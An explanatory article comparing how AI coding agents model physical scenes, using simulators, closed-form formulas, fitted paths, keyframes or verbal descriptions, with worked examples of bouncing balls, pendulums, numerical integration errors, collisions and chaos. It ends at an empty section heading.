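# Writing a simulator or describing the motion: how AI agents model physical scenes in code, and how reliable each method is

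## What is the difference between simulating a scene and describing its motion?

A coding agent is a language model that can write programs, run them and inspect the output. Given a video of a physical event, it can rebuild the event as a moving scene or predict what comes next, either by writing a simulator or by describing the motion directly. A simulator is a program that holds the state of the scene (where things are and how fast they move) and computes each next state from the last by a rule. A direct description gives the motion as positions over time, a set of stored poses or an account in words. The results can look the same on screen. *4DCodeBench* (Shen, Kovačič and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 videos of objects colliding, deforming, flowing and breaking, asked for programs that regenerate each scene in 3D, and let the agents choose the method. Some wrote particle solvers,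 while others drew curves through points they had picked.

A bouncing ball can show the difference between these methods. The ball falls from rest at a height of 1.225 metres onto a hard floor. Gravity accelerates it at 9.8 metres per second squared, air resistance is negligible, and the ball keeps 80% of its speed in each bounce (a coefficient of restitution of 0.8). It hits the floor after 0.5 seconds at 4.9 metres per second, rebounds at 3.92 metres per second, peaks at 0.784 metres 0.9 seconds after release, and lands again at 1.3 seconds. Suppose a video shows only those 1.3 seconds.

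### Five ways to write down a bouncing ball

A simulator of the ball needs a state, an update rule, a contact test and a loop:

```
y, v = 1.225, 0.0            # state: height, upward speed
g, e, dt = 9.8, 0.8, 0.001   # gravity, restitution, time step
repeat:
    v = v - g*dt             # update rule
    y = y + v*dt
    if y < 0 and v < 0:      # contact test
        y = 0
        v = -e*v
    record y
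```

Running this code produces the curve of the fall and the moment of impact, neither of which is written in it. The time step `dt` is the simulated time between one state and the next, and the result has a small error that depends on the size of `dt`. An agent that writes such a loop itself has made a custom simulation. It could instead set up the ball and the floor in a physics engine, a ready-made simulator such as the solvers inside the 3D graphics program Blender. The engine already contains the loop, so the agent supplies only the mass, restitution and starting height.

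This is close to the narrow definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013): a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. The philosopher Paul Humphreys once limited simulation to models that analytic methods cannot solve. That is too strict, because people also simulate many things they could solve on paper, such as the ball.

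On paper, the ball gives a derived formula, a function of time that follows from a physical law:

```
t1 = sqrt(2*h/g)             # moment of first impact
v1 = e*sqrt(2*g*h)           # speed just after it
height(t) = h - g*t^2/2                      for t < t1
          = v1*(t-t1) - g*(t-t1)^2/2         for t1 <= t <= t1 + 2*v1/g
```

With h = 1.225, `height(0.9)` returns 0.784 without computing any earlier state. The code has no contact test because whoever derived the formula worked out the impact beforehand and built it in. That is easy for one ball on one floor, but it soon gets harder in more complex scenes.

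A fitted path is also a function of time, but its author chose it to match the footage:

```
times   = [0.0,  0.2,  0.4,  0.5,  0.7,  0.9,  1.1,  1.3]
heights = [1.23, 1.03, 0.44, 0.00, 0.59, 0.78, 0.59, 0.00]
height(t) = curve_through(times, heights, t)
```

Here the agent has read eight heights off the video and run a curve through them, with a sharp corner at the bounce.

In keyframing, the agent stores poses at chosen moments and graphics software fills in the frames between them. At 30 frames per second, four poses cover the clip, with the ball at 1.225 metres at frame 0, on the floor at frame 15, at 0.784 metres at frame 27, and on the floor again at frame 39. A setting determines how the ball moves between these poses. Straight-line filling makes it descend at constant speed, and smooth easing slows it down just before it lands, whereas a falling ball speeds up. Adding keyframes makes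 the motion look right. Keyframing is only slightly different from using fitted paths. Shen and colleagues treat keyframing as a separate class but count hand-written tables of poses as analytic motion, so the difference is roughly whether the animation software or the agent's own code fills in the frames.

Finally, a narrative description gives the motion in words, with no code to execute. For example, the ball speeds up as it falls, hits the floor, rebounds to a little under two-thirds of its starting height, and keeps bouncing lower until it comes to rest. This description predicts the order of events, the contact with the floor, and even a ratio of heights, but it gives no position at 0.7 seconds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that work in text, observe that language models produce and consume free-form descriptions easily,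 but that these descriptions only weakly enforce consistency and completeness.

### Two meanings of "analytic"

Researchers usually put derived formulas and fitted paths under one heading. In *4DCodeBench* a solution is analytic if it evaluates a closed-form function of time, meaning an expression that gives the answer directly. The examples that Shen and colleagues list under that heading are a mixed lot:

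| What the analytic code does | Count |
|---|---|
| Runs smooth curves (splines) through chosen poses | 539 |
| Moves every point of a surface by a prescribed map | 312 |
| Applies ballistic formulas with gravity written in | 256 |
| Places objects along a curve by distance travelled | 236 |
| Reads poses from a hand-written table | 135 |
| Rebuilds a pile in each frame so that its volume stays constant | 107 |

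Only the ballistic formulas are clearly derived from a law of motion. The splines and pose tables are fitted paths.

The difference becomes clear when someone edits the code. In the derived formula, g, h and e are named quantities, and the law determines how everything else depends on them. Changing g to 1.62, the value on the Moon, moves the first impact from 0.5 to 1.23 seconds and slows the rebound to match. The fitted path has no g, so to make the same change, someone must replace most of the numbers in the lists and must already know the correct values.

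The shape of the curve doesn't show whether a program simulates a scene or describes its motion. An agent could fit a parabola to the first half-second of a ball's fall and get 1.22 − 4.87t². That is nearly the true curve, but nothing in the program connects the 4.87 to gravity or to the rebound that follows. A description can also get the motion wrong. The absolute value of a cosine, with its height shrinking over time, looks like bouncing, but it spaces the bounces evenly. A real ball's flights get shorter in time as they get lower. With a restitution of 0.8, each lasts 0.8 times as long as the one before. If the cosine's first landing is correct at 0.5 seconds, its second comes at 1.5 seconds, whereas a real ball's comes at 1.3.

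Some cases, such as the rebuilt piles, fall between simulation and description. The piles keep the amount of material constant, but no law governs how the grains move. For most questions about the ball, the derived formula belongs with the simulator, even though it has the same outward form as the fitted path. A count of "simulated" against "analytic" solutions is therefore a weaker guide to the physics than it seems.

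The practical differences are plainest when a user wants the same ball dropped from twice the height, 2.45 metres:

| Form | What the user must change | What the user can inspect | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | One number, then rerun | The rule, and height and speed at every step | Energy at each step; whether the ball enters the floor |
| Derived formula | One number | The law and its assumptions, such as no air | Whether the formula satisfies the law of motion |
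| Fitted path | Nearly all the times and heights | A list of points | Acceleration in flight, worked out from the curve |
| Keyframes | Nearly all the poses and their timing | Poses, plus the software's filling-in setting | Acceleration, from the finished frames |
| Narrative description | The wording, where it gives figures | The stated order of events and reasons | Consistency with itself and with the footage |

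Anyone can check the fitted path and the keyframes by computing whether the ball accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared between bounces. If it does not, the only quantities to correct are the positions themselves.

### World models, and three uses of "code world model"

A world model is anything an agent can use to predict how its surroundings will change, with or without its own actions. Many researchers define it more narrowly. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it as a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. They also warn that the term's meaning varies by field: in reinforcement learning it means the transition structure an agent learns in order to imagine futures before acting, while in computer vision it often means a video generator.

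A falling ball needs no action, so the wider definition suits physical scenes better. The narrower one still captures a real difference, which matters if a hand taps the ball upward at 0.7 seconds. The simulator can handle the tap by adding to `v` at that step and continuing. With `height(t)`, somebody has to derive a new formula for the motion from 0.7 seconds onward.

A code world model is a world model written as a program that people and agents can run, read and edit. Dainese, Alakuijala and Merler (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, used the term for Python programs that a language model writes to stand in for an environment, so that an agent can plan inside them. They argued that calling code could be more precise, reliable and interpretable than calling a language model, and much more efficient. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives speed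 as the motive, since querying a language model at every step is very slow. Li and colleagues describe the language model as the author of the world model rather than the world model itself, which consists of the code and whatever executes it. Both the ball simulator and the derived formula qualify as code world models.

Meta's CWM has almost the same name but is a different kind of object. It is a language model with 32 billion parameters, trained partly on execution traces, which record a Python program's local variables after each line runs (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025, *CWM*). The data included more than 120 million traced functions. The "world" it models is the Python interpreter. Given the ball simulator above, a model of this type would try to predict, without running the code, that after one pass through the loop `v` is −0.0098 and `y` is 1.2249902. Its knowledge is stored in network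 weights, which nobody can edit line by line.

A third use appeared in August 2026. In *Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026), a coding agent keeps the state of a world in code and renders it as a crude "proxy video" of simple shapes. The proxy steers a video diffusion model, a network that generates frames as pixels, which was fine-tuned on five hours of gameplay from *GTA V*. For the ball, the code would fix a rough blob's position in each frame, and the video model would supply the look of rubber, the shadow and perhaps the squash on impact. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave local motion and physical interactions to the video model, so part of the physics is outside the program. *Coda-DaVinci* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement, called Code2Video, with rough scenes built in Blender. Its agent still has to decide whether to script or simulate the motion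 in the rough scene.

### Four tests of reliability

The most common test is whether a program's output matches what the agent saw. On the 1.3-second clip, the simulator, the derived formula and the fitted path all pass. Keyframes pass if there are enough of them, and the narrative description passes only loosely. *4DCodeBench* scores this kind of match. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that prescribed trajectories can do well on it, and that the advantages of simulation under new conditions remain largely untested.

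Philosophers of science have long criticized how simulations are evaluated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Wendy Parker's objection that the evaluation is often "little more than side-by-side comparison of simulation output and observational data". As a remedy, Parker borrows Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, in which a good result supports a hypothesis only if that result would have been unlikely had the hypothesis been false. The match on the ball clip is weak evidence by that standard, because the fitted path would have matched even if its author knew nothing about gravity.

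A test of extrapolation, meaning prediction past the end of the footage, is harder to pass by copying. At 1.62 seconds the ball should be at the top of its next bounce, 0.50 metres up. The simulator predicts this by running longer. The two-part formula above covers only one bounce, and if used beyond its stated range, it puts the ball 1.76 metres under the floor. Adding a rule for later bounces, derived from the same law, fixes this. The fitted path has no data after 1.3 seconds, so its predictions beyond that point depend on the curve-fitting method.

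Another test is how the program responds to an intervention, meaning a change in a condition such as the drop height or the restitution. If there is no air resistance and the restitution stays the same, doubling the ball's mass should not change its motion, so a program whose heavier ball falls faster has failed. *PhysCodeGym* (2026), a benchmark of 156 tasks in which agents build physical scenes in Blender, includes a check of this kind called Mechanism Dependence, which uses matched physical interventions to test whether the modelled mechanism drives the motion. The check is useful because a program can contain a loop, a velocity and a gravity constant while the ball on screen follows a stored path.

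The remaining test is whether anyone can detect an error without footage for comparison. Chu and colleagues say a usable simulator must be coherent over long horizons, sensitive to interventions, and consistent with the governing laws, and that none of these conditions guarantees the others. Consistency with the laws helps most in finding errors. *PhysCodeGym* applies this condition through internal checks on scene structure, physical parameters and simulation states, and tests its protocol by planting known defects in submitted scenes.

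Such checks can catch more errors in a simulator than in the other forms, but not all of them. If an agent sets the restitution to 1.1, the ball climbs higher with every bounce, and tracking its energy reveals the mistake at the first impact. If the agent sets it to 0.7, the ball rebounds to 0.60 metres instead of 0.78, which breaks no law of physics, so the error can only be found by comparing the simulation with the video.

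## Where do formulas and time-stepping each break down?

Both methods can fail even when the law of motion and all the physical parameters are correct. A derived formula may not exist for the scene, or may rest on an assumption that doesn't hold there. A simulator nearly always returns an answer, but each step adds a small error, and these errors can build up until the motion is plainly wrong. How fast they build up depends on both the stepping rule and the step size.

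### One ball, solved and stepped

Suppose the ball from the earlier example, with restitution e = 0.8, falls from a height of h = 1 metre instead. Given these values and g = 9.81 metres per second squared, the whole motion follows from two facts. The ball takes sqrt(2h/g) seconds to fall, and when it leaves the floor at speed v, it returns after 2v/g seconds.

```
first impact:      t1 = sqrt(2*h/g) = 0.452 s, at 4.43 m/s
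later flights:     2*e*t1, 2*e^2*t1, ... = 0.722, 0.578, 0.462, ... s
time of impact n:  t1*(1 + 2*e + 2*e^2 + ... + 2*e^(n-1))
time to rest:      t1*(1 + e)/(1 - e) = 9*t1 = 4.06 s
```

The flight times form a geometric series with a finite sum, so the ball makes infinitely many bounces in 4.06 seconds and then lies still. Engineers call this Zeno behaviour. MathWorks' guide *Simulation of Bouncing Ball* gives the same result, with an extra term for a ball that starts with a push.

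A fixed-step simulator can detect an impact only at the end of a step. The table compares the exact impact times with those from the simple loop given earlier. Box2D's *Simulation*, the manual of a physics engine for two-dimensional games, recommends the larger step, 1/60 of a second, for good quality.

| Impact | Formula (s) | Step of 1/60 s | Step of 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.452 |
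| 2nd | 1.174 | 1.167 | 1.175 |
| 3rd | 1.752 | 1.733 | 1.753 |
| 5th | 2.584 | 2.533 | 2.584 |
| 10th | 3.579 | 3.350 | 3.564 |
| At rest | 4.064 | 3.400 | 3.977 |

With the larger step, the ball is 3 centimetres under the floor when the loop first detects contact. It then leaves the floor at 3.53 metres per second, and the flight should last 43.2 steps. The loop ends the flight after 43, so the ball lands slightly slower than it took off, and the next bounce starts with too little speed. Every flight loses a fraction of a step this way. Eventually the ball is too slow to clear the floor for even one step, and it stops two-thirds of a second early.

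A smaller time step reduces the error only modestly. In tests on a bouncing ball, Schindler and Acary found first-order convergence when impacts accumulated, which means halving the step halves the error.

A program could instead jump from one impact to the next, using the formula for each flight. It would get every impact time right, but it would never reach 4.06 seconds, because there is always another bounce to compute before then. By contrast, Acary writes in *Investigations toward higher resolution time–stepping schemes for NonSmooth Multibody Systems (NSMBS)* that fixed-step schemes are robust and can handle infinitely many impacts in a finite time, but their accuracy is very low even in free flight.

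### Where formulas run out

The textbook period of a pendulum is 2π·sqrt(L/g), or 2.01 seconds for a length L of 1 metre. Its derivation replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, which is accurate only for small swings. If the pendulum starts at 90 degrees, the true period is 2.37 seconds, 18% longer. A program that uses the small-angle formula looks right at first, but by the time a real pendulum completes its third full swing, at 7.1 seconds, the program draws the bob near the opposite end of its arc.

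An exact formula gives the period even for large swings, where the familiar small-angle formula is inaccurate. The exact period is the small-angle period divided by the arithmetic-geometric mean of 1 and the cosine of half the starting angle. This mean is found by replacing the two numbers with their average and the square root of their product, then repeating until they agree. For 90 degrees, 1 and 0.7071 become 0.8536 and 0.8409, and then both become 0.8472. Dividing the small-angle period of 2.006 seconds by 0.8472 gives 2.37 seconds. Calculating the angle at each moment requires elliptic functions, which numerical libraries provide.

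Orbits are harder to describe with a formula. A planet orbiting a star follows an ellipse, whose shape has a simple equation. The planet's position at a given time comes from Kepler's equation, M = E − ε·sin E, where M is proportional to the time elapsed, ε measures how elongated the orbit is, and E is the angle that fixes the position. Nobody can rearrange this to give E in elementary functions, so programs find E by successive approximation. This takes a short loop that is accurate and doesn't need the planet's earlier positions.

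Three bodies attracting each other have no general closed-form solution, though some special arrangements do. The mathematician Karl Sundman proved in the early twentieth century that an infinite series converges to the solution, but it converges far too slowly to be practical. A simulator needs only a few more lines of code to add the third body's pull.

Much simpler additions to a scene can also require deriving the formula again. If the 1-metre ball drifts sideways and hits a smooth wall, the fix is easy because the wall reverses only the sideways motion, so the vertical formula still holds. A second ball is harder to handle. Suppose it starts at the same moment from 1.5 metres, directly above the first, and both balls are tiny. The lower ball hits the floor at 0.452 seconds and rebounds at 3.54 metres per second. At that moment, the upper ball is half a metre above it and falling at 4.43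 metres per second. They collide 0.063 seconds later, about 20 centimetres above the floor.

After the balls first collide, the series for the bounce times no longer applies. The next event may be a floor impact or another collision between the balls, depending on their masses and restitution, and each possible order of events needs its own formula. In a simulator, the second ball adds a position, a speed and a contact test.

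Air resistance has a similar effect. If drag is proportional to the square of the speed, a ball's vertical fall still has an exact solution, but its rise after a bounce needs a different function. If the ball also moves sideways, no elementary formula describes its path. The simulator needs one extra term in its update rule in either case.

### How stepping errors grow

The simplest stepping rule, explicit Euler, computes both the new position and the new speed from the old values. Semi-implicit Euler differs only in using the new speed straight away to move the object. For a weight on a spring, with x for its displacement, v for its speed and w for its angular frequency (2π times the number of cycles per second), the two rules look like this:

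```
# explicit Euler              # semi-implicit Euler
x_new = x + v*dt              v = v - w^2*x*dt
v = v - w^2*x*dt              x = x + v*dt    # the new v
x = x_new
```

The weight's energy per unit of mass is (v² + w²x²)/2, and it should stay constant. When we substitute the explicit Euler values, the cross terms cancel, leaving the old energy multiplied by 1 + (w·dt)². This factor is greater than 1 for any step, so the energy can only grow. Roussel (2019) derives the same factor in terms of the spring's stiffness and the mass in *Symplectic integration methods*.

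At one cycle per second and a step of 0.01 seconds, w·dt is 0.0628, and each step adds 0.395% to the energy. A cycle takes 100 steps, so the weight gains 48% in energy per cycle (1.00395^100 ≈ 1.48). After ten cycles it has 51 times its original energy and swings seven times as wide. A step ten times smaller cuts the gain to 4% per cycle, which still compounds to 48% after ten cycles.

IPPP's *Harmonic motion*, a set of course notes, makes the same calculation for a pendulum and concludes that the method will fail at any step size. That is true for long runs, but in a one-second clip with a step of 0.001, the swing would be only 2% too wide, which a viewer could easily miss.

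Semi-implicit Euler avoids the growth in energy without extra computation. With the same spring and the step of 0.01, the energy rises and falls by about 3% within each cycle and keeps returning to its starting value. The method exactly conserves a slightly different quantity, v² + w²x² − w²·dt·x·v, which keeps the true energy within bounds. The simulated weight still runs 0.016% fast, so after about 3,000 cycles it is half a cycle ahead of the real one, an error that an energy check would not reveal.

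Hairer, Lubich and Wanner show how much the choice of stepping rule matters in *Examples and Numerical Experiments*, the opening chapter of their textbook on numerical integration. They simulated the five outer planets for 200,000 days. With explicit Euler and a step of 10 days, the planets spiralled outwards. Semi-implicit Euler kept them in their orbits with a step of 100 days, and the Störmer–Verlet method did so with a step of 200 days. Störmer–Verlet applies half of each step's change in speed before moving the object and the other half afterwards. For a single planet on an elongated orbit, explicit Euler gave what they call a completely wrong answer, even with steps a hundred times smaller than the successful methods used.

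More sophisticated rules can still drift. Hairer, Lubich and Wanner (2003), in *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method*, compare Störmer–Verlet with a rule by Runge that has the same order of accuracy. On an orbit, their first steps are identical, but Runge's rule deteriorates badly as the run goes on. Störmer–Verlet and semi-implicit Euler are symplectic, meaning they preserve a geometric property of the true motion (for one moving part, the area of any patch in the plane of position and momentum). This keeps the energy error small over very long runs.

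Common library solvers lack this property. Harvey Mudd College's *Differential Equations* simulates a spring for 100 seconds with RK45, a Runge–Kutta solver that adjusts its own step size. The simulated spring loses energy, and stricter tolerances reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. The loss hardly matters over a few seconds of motion, where RK45 is far more accurate than either Euler rule, but a cruder symplectic rule is safer over thousands of cycles.

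### Missed walls and sinking balls

Collisions cause a different kind of error, which can appear in a single step. A ball moving at 20 metres per second covers 0.333 metres in 1/60 of a second. Suppose a wall 0.1 metres thick has its near face at 5.1 metres. The ball is at 5.0 metres at the end of one step and 5.333 at the end of the next. It is never inside the wall when the program checks for collisions, so it passes through, an error game programmers call tunnelling.

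Whether the ball passes through the wall undetected depends on where the steps fall. If the ball is a point and its starting position is random, a step lands inside the wall only 30% of the time. A step of 0.005 seconds or less would guarantee a hit. With a step of 1/60 of a second, the highest safe speed is 6 metres per second, and a ball dropped from 2 metres exceeds that before it lands. The bouncing-ball loop avoids this problem only because its test counts everything below zero as floor.

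*Continuous Collision* (Catto, 2013), a talk by the creator of Box2D, describes four responses to a fast object passing through a floor between time steps. A programmer can ignore the bug, which is reasonable for flying debris that no player will notice. A programmer can also thicken the floor, though a faster object may still pass through. An engine can add "speculative" contacts that slow an object before it arrives, but bounces then need special handling because the object has no speed left when it touches the floor. Finally, the engine can compute the time of impact within the step.

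For the ball and the wall, one line of arithmetic gives the time of impact, because the ball reaches 5.1 metres after 0.3 of the step. For a spinning box, the program has to search for the time of impact. It checks that the box is clear of the wall at the start of the step and overlaps it at the end, then keeps halving the interval until it has narrowed down the moment of contact. Catto warns that an analytic solution quickly becomes intractable, especially for two moving bodies in three dimensions.

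Engines sweep only some pairs of objects because sweeping takes a lot of computation. By default, Box2D sweeps moving objects against fixed ones but not against each other. If the user marks a moving object as a "bullet", Box2D also sweeps it against other moving objects, except other bullets. Two fast balls can therefore pass through each other even in a program that uses a well-tested engine.

Engineering tools usually search for the moment of impact, a technique called event detection. Modelica University's *Bouncing Ball* explains it with the same 1-metre drop, written in Modelica, a language where users state the equations and a solver handles the stepping. When the height changes sign during a step, the solver finds the exact moment, reverses and scales the ball's velocity, and restarts from there.

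This fixes the early bounces but fails near the end. Just after a bounce, rounding makes it impossible to tell whether the ball has just hit the floor or is about to. Solvers therefore ignore further impacts until the ball has risen above a tiny height. The bounces shrink until one does not reach that height. The solver then misses the next impact, and the ball falls through the floor and keeps falling.

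Broman (2017), in *Hybrid Simulation Safety*, reproduced this with a ball of restitution 0.7 dropped from 3 metres. The last bounce before it fell through the floor was less than a billionth of a metre high. The 1-metre ball would get that low after 47 impacts, about 0.13 milliseconds before it should come to rest. Broman argues that the infinite series of bounces, known as Zeno behaviour, belongs to the model, but the fall through the floor is an error of the simulator, which should have stopped and reported it.

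Simulators usually handle this with an artificial rule for bringing the ball to rest. Modelica University adds a second surface 1 millimetre below the floor and switches gravity off when the ball reaches it. MathWorks describes one model that halts when it exceeds a limit of 1,000 consecutive impacts, and another that uses the link between speed and position to settle the ball at exactly zero. Box2D treats slow impacts as having no bounce. If the cut-off were 1 metre per second, the ball dropped from 1 metre would stop at its eighth impact, at 3.31 seconds, omitting the last three-quarters of a second of small bounces. That is a sensible trade-off for most scenes, but the time to rest then depends on a setting in the engine as well as on the restitution.

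### Stiffness and contact forces

The bounces so far have been instantaneous, but a program can also model the floor as a very stiff spring. This makes the scene stiff in the mathematical sense, meaning that it mixes slow and fast motion, and the fast motion determines how small the time step must be. Acary's *Time-Integration methods for nonsmooth contact dynamics with friction and impacts* uses the bouncing ball as the standard example, with its slow free flight and very fast impacts.

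If the ball has a mass of 1 kilogram and the floor must stop it within 1 millimetre, the spring needs a stiffness of about 20 million newtons per metre. Then w is about 4,430 per second, and the contact lasts 0.7 milliseconds. Semi-implicit Euler and Störmer–Verlet are stable only while w·dt is at most 2, as *Examples and Numerical Experiments* shows, so the step cannot exceed 0.45 milliseconds. With a step of 1/60 of a second, the ball is 3 centimetres into the floor before the spring acts. The spring then pushes with about 590,000 newtons for a whole step, and the ball leaves at nearly 10 kilometres per second.

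A time step just inside the stability limit can still produce inaccurate motion. In a test on a chain of stiff and soft springs, Hairer, Lubich and Wanner set w·dt to 1.5. The total energy stayed bounded, but the oscillations no longer matched the true ones.

Implicit methods, which compute the forces from the unknown new positions and solve for those positions, can take larger steps. The simplest, implicit Euler, is stable for such a spring at any step size, but it drains energy. With a step of 0.01, it removes about a third of the one-cycle-per-second spring's energy in each cycle. This energy loss is useful when a vibration is unwanted, but it ruins an orbit. In the outer-planet test, first Jupiter and then Saturn fell towards the Sun and were flung far away.

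Most physics engines compute whatever push keeps solid objects apart, which is called contact solving, instead of using stiff springs. This is difficult because contacts affect each other. Suppose two boxes of equal mass are stacked on a floor. In a step of 1/60 of a second, gravity gives both a downward speed of 0.16 metres per second. A sequential solver, which handles one contact at a time, first stops the lower box at the floor. It then handles the contact between the boxes, which leaves both moving down at 0.08 metres per second, so the lower box is sinking into the floor again.

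Each further pass halves the remaining speed, so seven passes bring it below 1% of the original. If the upper box is ten times heavier, each pass removes only an eleventh of the remaining speed, and getting below 1% takes 49 passes. If the engine stops sooner, the stack sinks or jitters. Box2D uses a sequential solver, and its manual advises users to give objects similar densities to keep stacks stable. The manual also warns that bounces are only approximate when an object has several contacts.

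Both formulas and simulators can fail when impacts are simultaneous. Broman places a ball of mass 2 at rest between two balls of mass 1 that approach from either side at speed 1, with no energy loss. By symmetry, the middle ball should stay still while the outer ones bounce back. In the OpenModelica software, the middle ball moved left, and when Broman swapped the order of the two collision rules in the code, it moved right. The program had computed each collision from the speeds before impact and kept only the later result for the middle ball. Working through the rules in their original order shows that total momentum changes from zero to −4/3.

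The result would be ambiguous even with a more careful solver. If the left ball arrives a moment early, the right ball leaves at a speed of 1.22 and the left one at 0.48. If the right ball arrives early, the speeds are swapped. The two outcomes do not converge as the delay shrinks to zero, so the rule for two-ball collisions doesn't determine the result of a three-way hit. Both methods need an added assumption, such as symmetry.

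### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Hairer, Lubich and Wanner test this on the Hénon–Heiles model, which describes a star moving inside a galaxy. At a low energy, the motion is regular and the error of each stepping rule grows steadily. At an energy 50% higher, the motion is chaotic and the error grows exponentially with explicit Euler, semi-implicit Euler and Störmer–Verlet. A bad rule can also make regular motion look chaotic, or chaotic motion look regular. Even with a step of 0.00001, explicit Euler added enough energy to turn the regular orbit chaotic, and implicit Euler removed enough to make the chaotic one look regular.

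Formulas have this problem too, as a puck sliding without friction among round posts shows. The posts have a radius of 10 centimetres and stand about 1 metre apart. The puck moves in a straight line between hits, and each rebound has an exact formula, so the calculation involves no time step. Shifting the puck sideways by a thousandth of a millimetre changes its rebound angle at a nearly head-on hit, and by the next post the puck is about 21 times further off course. After four such hits, the error is 19 centimetres, enough to miss a post entirely.

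More accurate measurement extends a prediction only slightly. If errors grow tenfold every second, an error of 1 millimetre in the starting positions grows to 10 centimetres in 2 seconds. Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends this to 5 seconds. Even an error of 10⁻¹⁶ metres, roughly the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic for distances of a metre, grows to 10 centimetres in 15 seconds.

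Averages are often predictable even when individual positions are not. Hairer, Lubich and Wanner point out that researchers in molecular dynamics usually want quantities such as temperature rather than the path of each atom. In their simulation of seven argon atoms, semi-implicit Euler and Störmer–Verlet gave the expected temperature behaviour, while explicit Euler gave wrong results. Similarly, for a chaotic scene such as a collapsing pile of blocks, a good simulator can give a plausible spread of debris without predicting where a particular block lands.

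### Which method suits which regime

The table assumes that the physical parameters are known. "Stepping" means a simulator with a symplectic rule, unless the entry specifies something else.

| Regime | Limit of the formula | Limit of stepping | Favoured method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free flight, or one ball on a flat floor | None without air resistance | Small timing errors at each bounce | Formula |
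| Bounces dying away to rest | None; the series has a finite sum | Needs an artificial rule for coming to rest | Formula |
| Small swings of a pendulum or spring | Error grows with the angle of a pendulum | Slow timing drift | Formula |
| Large swings of a pendulum | Needs elliptic functions | Slow timing drift | Either |
| Two bodies in orbit | Needs a short search for the position | Drift over many orbits | Formula |
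| Three or more attracting bodies | No usable general solution | Long runs need a symplectic rule | Stepping |
| Several objects that collide | Every order of events needs its own derivation | Approximate contact forces | Stepping, usually with a physics engine |
| Fast objects and thin walls | Hard for spinning shapes | Tunnelling | Stepping with a computed time of impact |
| Very stiff springs | Works only for simple systems | Tiny steps, or lost energy | Implicit stepping, or an instantaneous bounce |
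| Exactly simultaneous impacts | The collision rule may not fix the outcome | Result can depend on the order of the code | Neither without an added assumption |
| Chaotic motion, short term | Rarely available | Errors grow exponentially | Stepping with small steps |
| Chaotic motion, long term | Errors in the starting state grow exponentially | The same | Neither for positions; stepping for averages |

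## How reliable are predictions made in words, without running a program?

A language model can also predict what will happen in a physical scene without running code. It can describe the outcome, derive it in writing, or write out the state of the scene moment by moment, working out each state from the one before. How reliable the answer is depends mainly on how many steps it takes and whether the model starts from the right numbers.

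### How slips add up

Suppose a model tracks the ball dropped from 1.225 metres by writing down its height and speed every tenth of a second. At 0.3 seconds it swaps two digits and writes a speed of 2.49 metres per second instead of 2.94. Even if it makes no other mistake, it will predict that the ball lands at 0.52 seconds instead of 0.50 and rebounds to 0.70 metres instead of 0.78. The description still sounds plausible, but comparing the rebound height with the starting height would reveal the error. A ball that keeps 80% of its speed when it bounces should rebound to 64% of its starting height, and this one reaches only 57%.

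If each step is correct with probability p, and mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 39 steps | 100 steps | 1,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 14% | 0.6% | effectively 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 68% | 37% | 0.0002% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 27% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 88% |

Writing one line of text for each frame of the 1.3-second clip takes 39 steps, while the simulator, with a time step of 0.001 seconds, takes 1,300. A computer running that loop doesn't swap digits, so nearly all of its error comes from the stepping rule. To have a 90% chance of writing out the same 1,300 steps in text without a mistake, a model would have to average no more than one mistake in about 12,000 steps.

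Predictions made in words can be very accurate in simple worlds. Li and colleagues' survey of text world models cites a study in which language models predicted the next state with about 99% accuracy in structured text environments such as ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. The models had first trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs. The state in these environments is a short list of facts, such as which drawers are open, which is easier to carry forward correctly than a set of positions and speeds.

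The formula pⁿ doesn't account for a model rereading its work and fixing mistakes, which makes long runs more reliable than the table suggests. It also doesn't account for mistakes clustering in certain kinds of events. A model that handles free flight perfectly but gets most collisions wrong may average 99% on a set of test scenes, and that average would greatly overstate its accuracy on a game of pool.

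In practice, predictions get less reliable over long runs. The same survey describes agents that plan their way through websites by predicting what each click will do. When the agents looked only a few clicks ahead, short descriptions of what would change worked about as well as predictions of the full page, but the short descriptions got worse fastest as plans grew longer.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues ran the first systematic test of a language model as a simulator. They gave GPT-4 the current state of small text games and an action, asked for the next state, and concluded that it was not yet reliable. The test is now mostly of historical interest.

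### Simulator output as text

A simulator can also compute the motion step by step, leaving the language model only to interpret the result. Mind's Eye, a system from 2022, simulated the situation in a physics question and put the outcome into the language model's prompt, which improved the answers. To say which of two balls lands first, for example, the model would only have to read the result correctly instead of predicting the motion.

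Interpreting a simulation's output gets harder as the output gets longer. A simulation of the 1.3-second ball clip with a step of 0.001 seconds produces 1,300 heights and 1,300 speeds, and a scene with twenty objects produces many times more. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, argue that language models struggle to interpret such logs but do better with a list of events. For the ball, the list would have three entries after the release: a bounce at 0.5 seconds, a peak at 0.9 and another bounce at 1.3.

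The method learns small programs that find such events in a log, without anyone having to mark the events by hand. A person or a language model supplies a label, such as "elastic collision between objects X and Y". A language model then writes and rewrites candidate detectors for that label, and the method selects among them using an automatic score. A detector scores well if it finds similar events in simulations with similar motion, and if it finds something that the existing detectors miss. It loses points for being long or slow.

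Memery and Subr tested the detectors on thousands of scenes in three environments, two with physical puzzles and one with pool. Language models given the event lists were better at summarizing what had happened, answering questions about it, and turning a goal stated in words into a program that scores attempts at reaching it. The detectors have to be learned separately for each environment, so a library made for pool doesn't help with the puzzles.

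Like other descriptions in words, the event list leaves out most positions. If the simulator used the wrong restitution, the list will describe the wrong bounce just as clearly as it would the right one.

### Measuring motion from video

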